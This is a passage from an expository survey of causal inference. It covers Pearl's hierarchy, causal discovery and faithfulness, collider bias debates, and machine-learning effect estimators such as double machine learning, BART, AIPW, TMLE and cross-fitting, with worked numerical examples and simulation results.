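Pearl's ladder of causation sorts questions into three layers. The lowest layer, association, covers what one variable reveals about another. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if somebody changed a variable. The highest, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that complete knowledge of a lower layer almost never determines the answers on a higher one.

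They represent the world by a structural causal model, a set of equations that generates each variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors. A fully specified model determines the answer to every question on all three layers. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because for every model, another one produces the same observational data but different effects.

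One of their examples uses two coin flips for each patient. In the first world, one flip decides whether a patient gets a treatment and the other whether she recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second world, patients whose first flip is heads recover with or without treatment, those with tails and then heads recover only if treated, and those with two tails never recover. Patients get the treatment when their flips match. In both worlds, half the patients get treated, half recover, and treatment and recovery are independent. But in the second world, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the patients who would benefit never get the treatment.

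A randomised trial would distinguish between these two worlds. But if a trial finds no average effect, the treatment might do nothing or might save as many people as it kills, so the trial can't show whether a patient who took the treatment and died would otherwise have lived.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible, since causal assumptions can often supply the information the data lack. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the rival model is believable. A hospital could withhold a treatment from every patient who would benefit from it, but that would be odd. A defender of flexible methods could accept the theorem and reply that the rival explanations are usually far-fetched.

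### Can patterns of independence reveal causes?

Causal discovery is the attempt to learn the diagram itself from data. It works because some causal structures produce recognizable patterns in the data. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, both are associated with $X_3$, and neither adds anything to predictions of $X_4$ once $X_3$ is known. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) gives this as an example of a pattern from which an algorithm can conclude that $X_3$ causes $X_4$, provided there are no hidden common causes and one further assumption holds.

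Many patterns are less informative. The chains $X \to Z \to Y$ and $Y \to Z \to X$ both imply that $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, all three variables are 0 or 1, and each step copies the previous value with some chance of error. If that chance is 10%, setting $X$ to 1 in the first chain gives $Y$ an 82% chance of being 1. In the second chain the chance is 50%, because $X$ has no effect on $Y$. For two correlated variables alone, the discovery procedure returns "no conclusion".

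The further assumption is faithfulness: when two variables are independent, the reason is a missing arrow and not a coincidence in which two influences cancel out. Robins and colleagues illustrate it with cigarettes, $X$, disease, $Y$, and a hidden common cause, $Z$:

$$X = 0.9Z + e_X, \qquad Y = bX - 0.8Z + e_Y.$$

With each variable scaled to variance 1, the correlation between smoking and disease is $b - 0.72$. If $b$ is exactly 0.72, smoking does a lot of harm but has no correlation with disease. Exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, but near-cancellation can look the same in a finite sample. If $b$ is 0.73, the correlation is 0.01, which a study of 1,000 people can't distinguish from zero. A study of a million people could detect it, but not a correlation of 0.0001.

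Robins and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general. In any one faithful world, the procedure eventually gets the right answer as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all such worlds. Two of the four authors, Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes, had helped to invent the method, so the result cannot be dismissed as hostility towards it.

Discovery researchers responded by strengthening the assumption. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, gave two stronger versions under which the usual algorithms, some with modifications, have the missing guarantee of uniform consistency. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, later did the same with another version. Whether such an assumption holds depends on the subject. In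 systems that regulate themselves, opposing effects normally come close to cancelling. A good thermostat burns more fuel on cold days and keeps the house at a steady temperature, so fuel use and indoor temperature show hardly any correlation even though burning fuel heats the house.

Robins and Wasserman make a different argument in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*, one that also answers the objection that rival explanations are far-fetched. They accept faithfulness, but point out that the discovery results implicitly treat it as reasonably likely that $X$ and $Y$ have no unmeasured common cause. In epidemiology, economics and social science, there are so many potential common causes that at least one is very likely to be present. If the probability of no unmeasured common cause is small relative to the sample size, the data alone do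 not identify the causal relationships. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or exclude small effects, and that even a fairly large association cannot be called causal without subject knowledge.

Wasserman's lecture notes call causal discovery "statistically impossible". Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ occur in that order, each is associated with the next, and $X$ is independent of $Z$ given $Y$. By the logic of causal discovery, $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $Z$, and there are no confounders anywhere in the universe. Wasserman thinks the last conclusion should have been a hint that something was wrong.

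Data can sometimes rule out a causal diagram, so "impossible" is too strong if it means that data can contribute nothing. A diagram with missing arrows usually implies that certain variables are independent given others, and researchers can test this and discard a diagram that fails. But this test isn't always available. In the tutoring example, all three recorded variables are associated with one another whatever the analyst adjusts for, so neither diagram implies an independence that researchers could check.

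### An algorithm choosing among 100 covariates

Analysts with hundreds of variables often let an algorithm choose which ones to adjust for. Double machine learning, a popular family of methods, predicts both the outcome and the treatment from the covariates. In *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) tested a version that uses LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. One LASSO picks covariates that predict the outcome, a second picks covariates that predict the treatment, and an ordinary regression then adjusts for every covariate that either one picked.

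Each simulated dataset had 1,000 cases and 100 covariates, a few of them relevant and the rest noise. The true effect was 1. When ten covariates were relevant, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each causal structure. The table shows the average error for different numbers of relevant covariates.

| Role of the relevant covariates | 1 relevant | 10 relevant | 50 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
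| Confounders | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pre-treatment colliders | −0.054 | −0.120 | −0.134 |
| Mediators that share a hidden cause with the outcome | −0.134 | −0.534 | −0.728 |

When the relevant covariates were confounders, double machine learning worked perfectly and easily beat a simpler LASSO that selected covariates only by how well they predicted the outcome. With colliders, the advantage disappeared. The simpler method's error was −0.119, practically the same as double machine learning's, although it typically picked five of the colliders while double machine learning picked all ten. These colliders share hidden causes with the treatment and so predict it well, and the second LASSO in double machine learning selects variables that predict the treatment. In the last row, the true effect is the part that doesn't pass through the mediators, and even one bad variable among a hundred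 shifted the estimate by 13%.

These errors depend on numbers the researchers chose, including strong links between the colliders and the treatment. Their example with real data is milder. Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn had estimated the pay gap between American men and women in six years between 1981 and 2011, adjusting for about 50 characteristics. They left out marital status because it probably responds to women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues made marital status available to double machine learning, the algorithm selected it in all six years, and the estimated gaps were 10.6% larger on average than in an ordinary regression without it. For 2011, the estimate rose from 13.5% to 15%. The increase is a bias only if marriage and wages share hidden causes, which the researchers find plausible but cannot show.

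Hünermund and colleagues' objection to the usual argument for double machine learning is stronger than their numerical results. The method assumes ignorability given the covariates, so its capacity to handle hundreds of them can't justify that assumption, although supporters say it makes ignorability more believable. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) likewise tells researchers to argue from theory and domain knowledge that no important confounder is missing and that every included variable is a good control. Hünermund and colleagues still recommend the method for finding the right shape of the relationship once someone has justified a small set of controls.

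### Should researchers adjust for everything?

Some eminent statisticians have thought this worry about colliders is exaggerated. Rubin (2008) argues that researchers should design an observational study to approximate a randomised experiment, without looking at the outcomes. On that view, it seems natural to balance every recorded pre-treatment characteristic, as randomisation would. Paul Rosenbaum wrote that there was no reason to avoid adjusting for a variable that describes people before treatment.

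In 2008 Ian Shrier asked Rubin, in a letter to *Statistics in Medicine*, whether adjusting could increase bias. In the bad-tempered exchange that followed, Rubin wrote that leaving out some observed covariates was "nonscientific ad hockery", and that the bias Shrier had in mind was as rare as a cone balanced on its tip. *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (Pearl, 2009) replied that the bias comes from the structure of the diagram and does not require finely balanced numbers.

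Pearl took an example from Rubin's own work on tobacco litigation, where the list of covariates began with seat-belt use. Seat-belt use reflects a person's attitude to social norms, which may affect smoking, and to health and safety, which may affect lung disease. It doesn't itself affect smoking or lung disease. If the two attitudes are independent, seat-belt use plays the same role as the reading score, and adjusting for it creates bias where there was none.

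Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, sided with Rubin in *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference*. He has also argued that social science has almost no true zeros, so two attitudes in the same person are unlikely to be exactly independent.

Ding and Miratrix showed that if all relationships are linear and the hidden causes are independent, adjusting for a collider produces a bias roughly equal to the product of four correlations, one for each arrow in the path from treatment to outcome. The bias is about 0.0016 when all four are 0.2 and 0.008 when they are 0.3. Ordinary confounding involves a product of only two correlations. If seat-belt use were both a collider and a confounder, with every link equal to 0.2, the bias would be 0.056 without adjustment and 0.0017 with it. The tutoring example produced a large error because its four correlations lie between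 0.58 and 0.71, which is unusually strong for social data.

They also doubt the seat-belt diagram. Income and family background probably affect both attitudes, and someone who is careful about health is less likely to smoke. If so, seat-belt use is a rough stand-in for a confounder, and adjusting for it will usually help. Ding and Miratrix concluded that, in linear systems, adjusting for all pre-treatment covariates is reasonable except in extreme cases.

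Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted Ding and Miratrix's algebra but rejected their conclusion. With correlations of 0.2 to 0.3, adjusting introduced a bias 21% to 33% as large as the confounding bias it was meant to remove, and with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 the two biases were about equal. Depending on their signs, the biases can also reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, answered that reinforcement requires an odd combination, in which two hidden traits tend to occur together but push the covariate in opposite directions. They had found no such case in the published examples they reviewed. Even with the worst possible combination of signs, adjusting increased the bias by only about 17% when every correlation was 0.2.

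Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, tried nearly 27 million combinations of strengths and signs in a model that allowed for both kinds of bias. Adjusting clearly helped in 50% of them, made little difference in 41% and clearly hurt in 9%, though the harm in those cases tended to be large. These percentages describe only the combinations tried, and nobody knows how often each combination occurs in nature.

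As a rule of thumb, Ding and Miratrix are right that an analyst who knows little about a pre-treatment variable should probably adjust for it. But the three-premise argument holds even if harmful covariates are rare, because its conclusion is only that they can't be identified from the fit. As Thoemmes says, a researcher who adjusts for everything would never know whether theirs was one of the bad cases. Ding and Miratrix themselves justify adjusting for seat-belt use with what they know about income, families and smokers.

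### When experts draw the wrong diagram

A choice of adjustment variables that depends on knowledge can be wrong if the knowledge is wrong. Wasserman notes that formulas derived from a causal graph are correct only if the graph is correct.

Ding and Miratrix found plausible missing arrows in all three diagrams they examined, which researchers had published as examples of pre-treatment colliders. One diagram, about whether a class of antidepressants causes lung cancer, showed heart disease as a collider with two hidden causes, depression and smoking, and no arrow between them. Ding and Miratrix think it very likely that depression affects whether people smoke. Another diagram, about how teachers' methods affect children's reading, treated a teacher's knowledge of reading only as a collider. That knowledge could easily affect both how she teaches and how well her pupils read, which would make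 it a confounder the study should adjust for.

Both mistakes are omissions, and they are easy to make. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it means assuming that an effect is exactly zero, while drawing one only allows for an effect.

Careful thought about which variables to adjust for may also leave the choice unchanged. Thoemmes describes a project on chronic pain and depression in which he and his colleagues spent many hours drawing a diagram and debating the covariates. They ended up adjusting for every pre-treatment variable they had, as Ding and Miratrix would have advised at the start. Thoemmes still thought the time was well spent, because they had checked for variables that could have increased the bias.

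The argument shows that somebody has to supply causal assumptions, but not that experts will supply the right ones. Researchers who hand every column to an algorithm are still assuming a diagram in which every column is safe to adjust for, and because nobody has drawn it, nobody is likely to notice a mistake. Ding and Miratrix could criticise the antidepressant diagram because it had been published. They advise researchers who are unsure of a diagram to calculate how much the bias would change if the doubtful arrows were real.

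## How machine learning is used to estimate an effect

Even experts who have chosen the covariates well may not know how those covariates affect the outcome. A cardiologist may be sure that age and kidney function affect survival after surgery but not know whether the risk jumps at 75, or whether weak kidneys matter more in older patients. Anyone who writes down a regression formula has to commit to an answer, and Naimi, Mishler and Kennedy (2021) warn in *Challenges in Obtaining Valid Causal Effect Estimates With Machine Learning Algorithms* that a misspecified model converges very quickly to the wrong number.

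Letting the data determine the shape avoids this, but flexible fits need far more data. Naimi and colleagues give a standard formula in which the typical error of a flexible fit shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $d$ the number of covariates, and $\beta$ the number of derivatives the true relationship has, a measure of its smoothness. With a correct regression formula the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many patients. With a flexible fit, $\beta = 2$ and four covariates, halving the error takes 16 times as many. With 20 covariates it takes 4,096 times as many. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

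An analyst who wants an average effect needs only one number, and much of the research on flexible methods is about getting that number right from models that don't fit very well.

### BART

BART gives the most direct estimate. A simple version could predict the risk of death with just two trees. One tree gives 0.42 for severe cases and 0.12 for mild ones. The other gives −0.05 for treated patients aged 70 or under, −0.02 for older treated patients, and 0 for the untreated. The model adds the two numbers, so a 60-year-old with a severe case has a predicted risk of 0.42 without the drug and 0.37 with it.

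As with any outcome model, the analyst then averages the difference between each patient's two predictions. If 60% of the patients are 70 or under, the average is 0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × (−0.02) = −0.038, or 3.8 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The drug works less well in patients over 70, but the analyst didn't have to specify this interaction in advance, an advantage that *Bayesian additive regression trees and the General BART model* (2019) stresses.

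Real BART models use many more trees. They also include a prior, a built-in preference for shallow trees with small contributions, which keeps any one tree from explaining much by itself. The software cycles through the trees repeatedly, revising each one to fit what the others leave unexplained. Each round produces slightly different trees and therefore a slightly different estimate of the average effect. The spread of these estimates gives an interval for the effect. BART began as a prediction method, described in *BART* (2008). According to *Tree-Based Bayesian Treatment Effect Analysis* (2018), Hill applied it to treatment effects in 2011.

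Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate, because the analyst fits a predictor and plugs its predictions into the identification formula.

### Why a good predictor can give a bad effect

Flexible methods avoid fitting noise through regularisation, which means preferring simpler models. A regularised model may shrink or drop a covariate's contribution if the covariate adds little to predictive accuracy. This is sensible for prediction, but it can badly distort an estimate of an effect.

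Suppose doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, and let

$$A = 2X + V, \qquad Y = 0.1A + 0.2X + U,$$

where $A$ is the dose, $X$ is severity, $Y$ is a symptom score, and $X$, $V$ and $U$ are independent with variance 1. The true effect of a unit of dose is 0.1. Because the dose already reveals most of what there is to know about severity, a model that drops $X$ predicts almost as well as the true one, with a mean squared error of 1.008 instead of 1. But its coefficient on dose is

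$$0.1 + 0.2 \times \frac{\text{Cov}(X,A)}{\text{Var}(A)} = 0.1 + 0.2 \times \frac{2}{5} = 0.18.$$

The estimated effect has nearly doubled, while accuracy has fallen by less than 1%. Once the dose is known, severity adds little to the prediction of symptoms. But severity strongly predicts the dose, and training a model only to predict symptoms does nothing to make it account for that.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, call this regularisation bias. They simulated it using a random forest on data that should have suited the method, because the outcome depended smoothly on a few variables. The plug-in estimates were still centred far from the true effect.

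BART's preference for simple trees can do the same harm. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) warns that models which predict well can give badly biased effect estimates when confounding is strong. Its remedy is to estimate the propensity score first and give it to the outcome model as an extra covariate, so that a single variable summarises whatever drives treatment. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) reports that Linero and Zhang blame the bias on "prior dogmatism": BART's default settings favour simple relationships, so an analyst who accepts them unknowingly favours the assumption that there is little confounding.

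### The doubly robust correction

A more general remedy combines an outcome model with a propensity score. Let $\hat\mu_1(x)$ and $\hat\mu_0(x)$ be the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and $\hat\pi(x)$ the estimated propensity score. The doubly robust estimate is the average, over all patients, of

$$\underbrace{\hat\mu_1(X) - \hat\mu_0(X)}_{\text{predicted effect}} + \underbrace{\frac{A}{\hat\pi(X)}\{Y - \hat\mu_1(X)\}}_{\text{correction from the treated}} - \underbrace{\frac{1-A}{1-\hat\pi(X)}\{Y - \hat\mu_0(X)\}}_{\text{correction from the untreated}}.$$

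The first two terms are the plug-in estimate. The other two take the prediction errors for patients whose outcomes are known and weight them to represent the whole population. This formula is also called augmented inverse probability weighting, or AIPW.

In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 32.5% death rate for anyone who takes the drug and 20% for anyone who doesn't. The plug-in estimate is then that the drug raises the death rate by 12.5 points, when it actually lowers it by 5. Weighting by the correct propensity scores gives death rates of 22% with the drug and 27% without it. The treated predictions were therefore 10.5 points too high and the untreated ones 7 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 12.5 − 10.5 − 7 = −5 points. Now suppose instead that the outcome model is correct but the analyst gives every patient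 the same 40% propensity score. The prediction errors average zero in every group, so the correction is zero despite the wrong weights, and the estimate is again −5 points.

If both models are wrong, the error depends on their product. Among patients with covariates $x$, the bias in the estimated average outcome under treatment is

$$\hat\mu_1 + \frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}(\mu_1 - \hat\mu_1) - \mu_1 = \frac{(\hat\mu_1 - \mu_1)(\hat\pi - \pi)}{\hat\pi}.$$

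Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"*, show that the total bias is at most a constant times the product of the typical errors of the outcome model and the propensity score. If $n$ = 10,000 and each model is off by about 0.1, the product is 0.01, roughly the size of the sampling noise, $1/\sqrt{n}$, for an outcome that varies by about one unit between patients. A plain plug-in estimate based on the same outcome model can keep an error near 0.1, ten times the noise, and a 95% interval around it would then almost never contain the true effect.

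With double robustness, two flexible models that each converge slowly can together give an estimate about as precise as if the correct form of both had been known. Naimi and colleagues consider this a larger benefit than the one researchers often cite, protection against leaving a confounder out of one of the two models, because few analysts would include a confounder in one model and not the other.

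The benefit has limits. The usual theory holds if both errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which at 10,000 patients is 0.1. Bonvini and colleagues calculate that a study with 20 covariates would generally need an outcome model and a propensity score with more than 20 derivatives between them. Other structure can also be enough, such as an outcome that depends on only a few of the covariates. But according to Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, no known method reaches $n^{-1/4}$ if a relationship involves many covariates and has no simplifying structure. Dividing by $\hat\pi$ also makes the constant large when some patients had very little chance of treatment.

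### Super Learner and targeted maximum likelihood

An analyst who doesn't know whether a regression or a forest will predict better can use both with Super Learner, a procedure that combines a library of methods. It divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits every method on nine of them and predicts the tenth, and repeats this until it has predicted every part. It then finds the mixture that predicts best, perhaps 60% regression and 40% forest. The analyst uses one mixture for the outcome and another for the propensity score.

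Targeted maximum likelihood estimation, or TMLE, then corrects the outcome predictions before plugging them in. For a yes-or-no outcome, the correction for the treated predictions is

$$\text{logit}\,\hat\mu_1^*(x) = \text{logit}\,\hat\mu_1(x) + \frac{\hat\epsilon_1}{\hat\pi(x)},$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\{p/(1-p)\}$. The software chooses the single number $\hat\epsilon_1$ so that the weighted prediction errors among treated patients add up to zero. It does the same for the untreated and then averages the difference between the corrected predictions. In the hospital whose outcome model ignored severity, the correction would lower the average treated prediction from 32.5% to 22%.

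TMLE and AIPW remove the same error, but TMLE does so by adjusting the predictions themselves. Its estimate of a difference between two probabilities therefore always lies between −1 and 1, while an AIPW estimate can fall outside that range.

### Double machine learning and causal forests

Double machine learning came out of econometrics. In its best-known form it assumes that treatment has the same effect on everyone and leaves the role of the covariates open. After predicting both treatment and outcome from the covariates, the analyst regresses what is left of the outcome on what is left of the treatment:

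$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \{A_i - \hat\pi(X_i)\}\{Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\}}{\sum_i \{A_i - \hat\pi(X_i)\}^2},$$

where $\hat m(x)$ is the predicted outcome for patients with covariates $x$, treated and untreated together. In the hospital, a sixth of mild cases got the drug, so a treated mild case had 5/6 more treatment than expected. Her chance of death was 10%, against 14.2% for mild cases overall. A treated severe case had 1/4 more treatment than expected, and a chance of death of 40% against 41.25%. Dividing the second difference by the first gives −5 points in both groups.

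This also fixes the example with doses. If the analyst subtracts the dose that severity predicts, only $V$ remains, and $V$ is unrelated to severity. Regressing symptoms on $V$ then gives 0.1 even if the outcome model has dropped severity altogether. Small mistakes in either model have almost no direct effect on the estimate, a property called Neyman orthogonality. The error that remains is again a product of the two models' errors.

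When effects may differ between people, double machine learning can use the doubly robust formula instead. The schools then differ mostly in vocabulary. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) explains that AIPW, TMLE and double machine learning solve the same estimating equation and agree in large samples under standard conditions, although an analyst who runs two packages on the same data will often get different numbers.

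Causal forests, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed, estimate how a treatment's effect varies from one kind of patient to another. Each tree in the forest splits patients where the estimated effect differs, rather than where their outcomes differ, as an ordinary regression tree does. It might split them at age 70, for example, if the drug works less well after that. Each tree uses one part of its data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects, so that if a split is based on noise, the same noise doesn't exaggerate the estimated difference.

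To estimate the effect for a particular patient, the forest weights every other patient by how often the two land in the same final group, then applies the formula for $\hat\theta$ above with those weights. The average effect across all patients usually comes from a doubly robust correction to these individual estimates. Despite its similar name, the Bayesian causal forest is a different method, the version of BART that adds the propensity score.

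### Cross-fitting

Another problem arises when a model makes predictions for the same patients it was trained on, and neither a second model nor a correction protects against it. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate it with a contrived outcome model that moves its baseline prediction for each patient slightly towards her actual outcome. If the prediction moves 10% of the way, it includes 10% of the treatment's effect on her. Subtracting the prediction from her outcome then removes that part of the effect, so the estimate shrinks by 10%.

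Cross-fitting prevents this by making each patient's predictions with models fitted to other patients. With 3,000 patients and five folds, the analyst fits both models on patients 601 to 3,000, predicts for patients 1 to 600, and then repeats this for each of the other folds. All 3,000 patients contribute to the final estimate. The cross-validation inside Super Learner chooses the mixture, but the software then refits that mixture on all the data it was given, so cross-fitting is still needed.

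Karim and Fu (2026), in *When Sample-Splitting Choices Matter in TMLE and AIPW*, tested how cross-fitting affects coverage, which is how often a method's 95% intervals contain the true value. They simulated 2,500 studies of a cholesterol drug, each with 3,000 patients. With simple learners and good overlap, coverage was 93% to 94% for the methods that used all the data, with or without cross-fitting. With a random forest for both models and no cross-fitting, coverage fell to 38% for TMLE and 48% for AIPW. Cross-fitting both models raised it to between 91% and nearly 100%, but some of the intervals were much wider than necessary.

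The lowest coverage, 12%, came from cross-fitting the outcome model but not the propensity score. A recent version of a popular R package does roughly this under one of its default settings. Karim and Fu did not isolate the reason for the low coverage, but flexible models can memorise who got treated. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues found a clear case of this in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026), using a pre-trained neural network and samples of 200. The network gave a treated patient a higher probability of treatment than an untreated one 95% to 97% of the time when it had been fitted to those patients, and 70% to 72% of the time when it had not.

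The same thing can happen in real data. Karim and Fu analysed records of 5,735 critically ill adults, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart. Adding a random forest to the library cut the standard errors of the methods without cross-fitting from about 0.013 to 0.005, a reduction that would normally require almost seven times as many patients. The standard errors of the fully cross-fitted methods hardly changed.

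### Two simulation studies that seem to disagree

Naimi and colleagues wanted to warn epidemiologists that machine learning can do worse than ordinary regression. Their simulated patients had four independent, normally distributed covariates, $C_1$ to $C_4$, which affected treatment through a logistic formula. The outcome was

$$Y = 120 + 6A + 3(C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + C_4) + \text{noise},$$

so the true effect was 6. In the simple scenario the analyst saw the covariates themselves. In the complex one, the analyst saw only distorted versions, such as $\exp(C_1/2)$ and $(C_2 + C_4 + 20)^2$, which made the ordinary regressions badly wrong. The machine learning was a Super Learner mixture of random forests and gradient boosting, another method that combines many trees. The table gives the coverage of TMLE without cross-fitting.

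| | 200 patients | 1,200 patients | 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, simple scenario | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Regression, complex scenario | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Machine learning, simple scenario | 22% | 24% | 29% |
| Machine learning, complex scenario | 7% | 5% | 3% |

With 200 patients, machine learning had lower coverage than a regression with the wrong formula. AIPW with machine learning did even worse, with coverage of 2% or less throughout. Naimi and colleagues advise against plug-in and weighting estimates that rely on a single machine-learning model, which were also more biased than the doubly robust estimates.

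Cross-fitting brought coverage close to 95% in the simple scenario at some sample sizes. In the complex scenario, the only approach that succeeded combined cross-fitting, a doubly robust formula, a larger library that included smooth curves, and all two-way interactions between covariates.

That success looks fragile. When Weckstein and colleagues reran the design with the same kind of library and cross-fitting, coverage was only 69% in the complex scenario with 1,200 patients, compared with 93% for the pre-trained network. They also found that a standard check can mislead. After weighting with ordinary regression, the treated and untreated groups appeared well balanced on the distorted covariates, but they still differed on the true ones, and the estimated effect was heavily biased.

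Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *All models are wrong, but which are useful?*, reached a much more favourable verdict. They objected that most simulations test only a few hand-picked situations, so they drew 3,000 data-generating processes at random. Each had a binary treatment and outcome, five binary covariates, and one covariate with 100 levels. They generated up to 250 datasets from each process at sample sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000, or 1,773,000 datasets in total. They used these to compare logistic regression, propensity score weighting, BART, and cross-fitted TMLE with Super Learner.

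The flexible methods did best when there were enough data and the true relationships were complicated. With 1,000 patients, interactions among up to three covariates, and effects that varied between patients, bias exceeded 10 percentage points in 11.1% of the data-generating processes for logistic regression, 13.3% for weighting, and none for BART or TMLE. When the effect was the same for every patient, median coverage in such complex processes was 55% for logistic regression, 47% for weighting, 98% for BART, and 94% for TMLE.

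Flexible methods lost little accuracy in the simplest processes, even with 100 patients. Cross-fitted TMLE had about the same bias as logistic regression there, and BART had somewhat more bias but less overall error. Without cross-fitting, TMLE's confidence intervals contained the true effect only 82% of the time in the simplest setting, which agrees with Naimi and colleagues' findings.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different procedures. The poor results in the table come from forests and boosting without cross-fitting, while Rudolph and colleagues' TMLE used cross-fitting and a library that included ordinary regression, which does well when the true relationships are simple. The covariates also differed. Five yes-or-no variables define only 32 kinds of patient, so a sample of 1,000 has about 30 of each on average, and trees can find interactions easily. Four continuous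 covariates, all distorted, are much harder to model because a tree has to approximate every curve with steps.

BART is an exception to the advice against single-model estimates. Rudolph and colleagues chose it partly because it had done well in competitions, and it performed well without a propensity score, although its intervals tended to be wider than necessary. Naimi and colleagues didn't test it. Neither study included a missing confounder, and both used far fewer covariates than a typical hospital record contains. The studies support using flexible methods carefully, but give little indication of how often the extra care matters in practice.

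### Does better prediction give a better estimate?

An analyst with real data can measure prediction error on held-out patients but can't check coverage, because the true effect is unknown. *When Prediction Error Is Not Enough* (Cao, 2026) shows that choosing the learner that predicts best can give a poor estimate of the effect. The simulated datasets had 1,000 people and ten covariates, with a true effect of 1. The best predictor of both treatment and outcome was an additive model, which fits a separate curve for each covariate but no interactions. It overestimated the effect by about 0.06, and its intervals covered the true effect only 55% of the time. XGBoost, a version of gradient boosting, predicted less well but, with cross-fitting, had a bias of −0.006 and coverage of 93%.

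This happened because an interaction between two covariates affected both the treatment and the outcome. An additive model can't represent an interaction, so it made related errors about treatment and outcome for the same people. The bias depends on the product of these two errors, averaged over people, so two small errors that coincide can cause more bias than two larger ones that don't. Prediction scores measure each model's errors separately and can't show whether they coincide.

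By contrast, *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared estimates from a real company's data with the result of an experiment and found that models that predicted better usually gave closer estimates. Flexible models left at their default settings were among the worst, and careful tuning made a large difference. The two findings are compatible because better prediction usually reduces both errors, but may not when the best-predicting model misses something that affects both treatment and outcome. *Hyperparameter Tuning for Causal Inference with Double Machine Learning* (2024) examined the same question on data from a 2019 competition. Cao summarises its answer as mixed: prediction scores can help in choosing a model, but how much they help depends on the learner and the causal setting.

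Bonvini and colleagues add a theoretical reason for caution. The amount of smoothing that is best for prediction isn't always best for estimating an effect. Some estimators do better with less smoothing than prediction calls for, but nobody has a generally reliable way to choose how much less.

### What the analyst still decides

All of these methods require someone to choose the learners, and reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. Ahrens and colleagues revisited a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job on an online labour market, in which the covariates included the text of the job descriptions. The estimates varied enough with the learner to change the economic conclusion, and it was hard to know in advance which learner to prefer. Because the data are split at random, the estimate can also change with the computer's random seed. Repeating the splits and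 taking the median estimate reduces this problem.

Subject knowledge can also help decide what the library includes. A doctor who knows that a drug is dangerous only for patients with weak kidneys can make sure the library includes that interaction. In Cao's simulation, including such an interaction would have corrected the additive model.

Analysts also have to decide how to handle patients who had almost no chance of treatment. Because these patients can get enormous weights, analysts usually raise very low propensity scores to some minimum or drop the patients. Karim and Fu tried different minimums in a study comparing job trainees with people from a national survey, about 90% of whom had an estimated chance of training below 1%. Raising the minimum from 0.004 to 0.05 changed the estimated gain in employment from 9.0 to 6.3 percentage points. It also shrank the standard error more than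 fourfold, but this apparent gain in precision came only from the choice of minimum.

The choice of formula also mattered. With the minimum at 0.025, three versions of TMLE gave gains of about 7 to 8 points, while AIPW gave 1 point. In simulations with poor overlap, AIPW intervals contained the true value more often than TMLE intervals did, but still less than 95% of the time. If the analyst drops patients instead, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the remaining population is worth studying.

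The choice of software can even change which average effect is estimated. Suppose the drug in the invented hospital cut the death rate by 10 points in mild cases and did nothing in severe ones. The average reduction would be 6 points over all patients and 2.5 points over those who actually got the drug. Double machine learning in its constant-effect form would give 5.3 points, because its formula gives extra weight to groups in which the chance of treatment was closest to 50%. All three numbers are correct averages of the same effects, but over different mixes of patients.

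## The 2016 competition between causal inference methods

Researchers who invent a method usually test it on data they simulated themselves, against two or three other methods that they know less well. In 2016 five researchers tried to remove this advantage by creating the data and letting other people analyse them. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) reports how 30 methods performed. The organisers allowed themselves to enter only a simple linear regression, as a baseline, and published their code so that anyone could repeat the competition.

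For the black-box part, contestants wrote a program without seeing any data, and the organisers ran it on 7,700 datasets. For the do-it-yourself part, contestants received 20 datasets and could analyse each one however they liked. The organisers also ran the black-box programs on those 20, so the two approaches could be compared directly.

### Real pregnancies, simulated effects

The covariates came from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, which followed pregnant women and their children from 1959 to 1974 and covered more than 55,000 pregnancies. The organisers imagined a twin study of how birth weight affects IQ, and chose 58 covariates that a researcher might have adjusted for. Dropping incomplete records left 4,802 observations. Real covariates are correlated in messy ways that most simulations don't reproduce.

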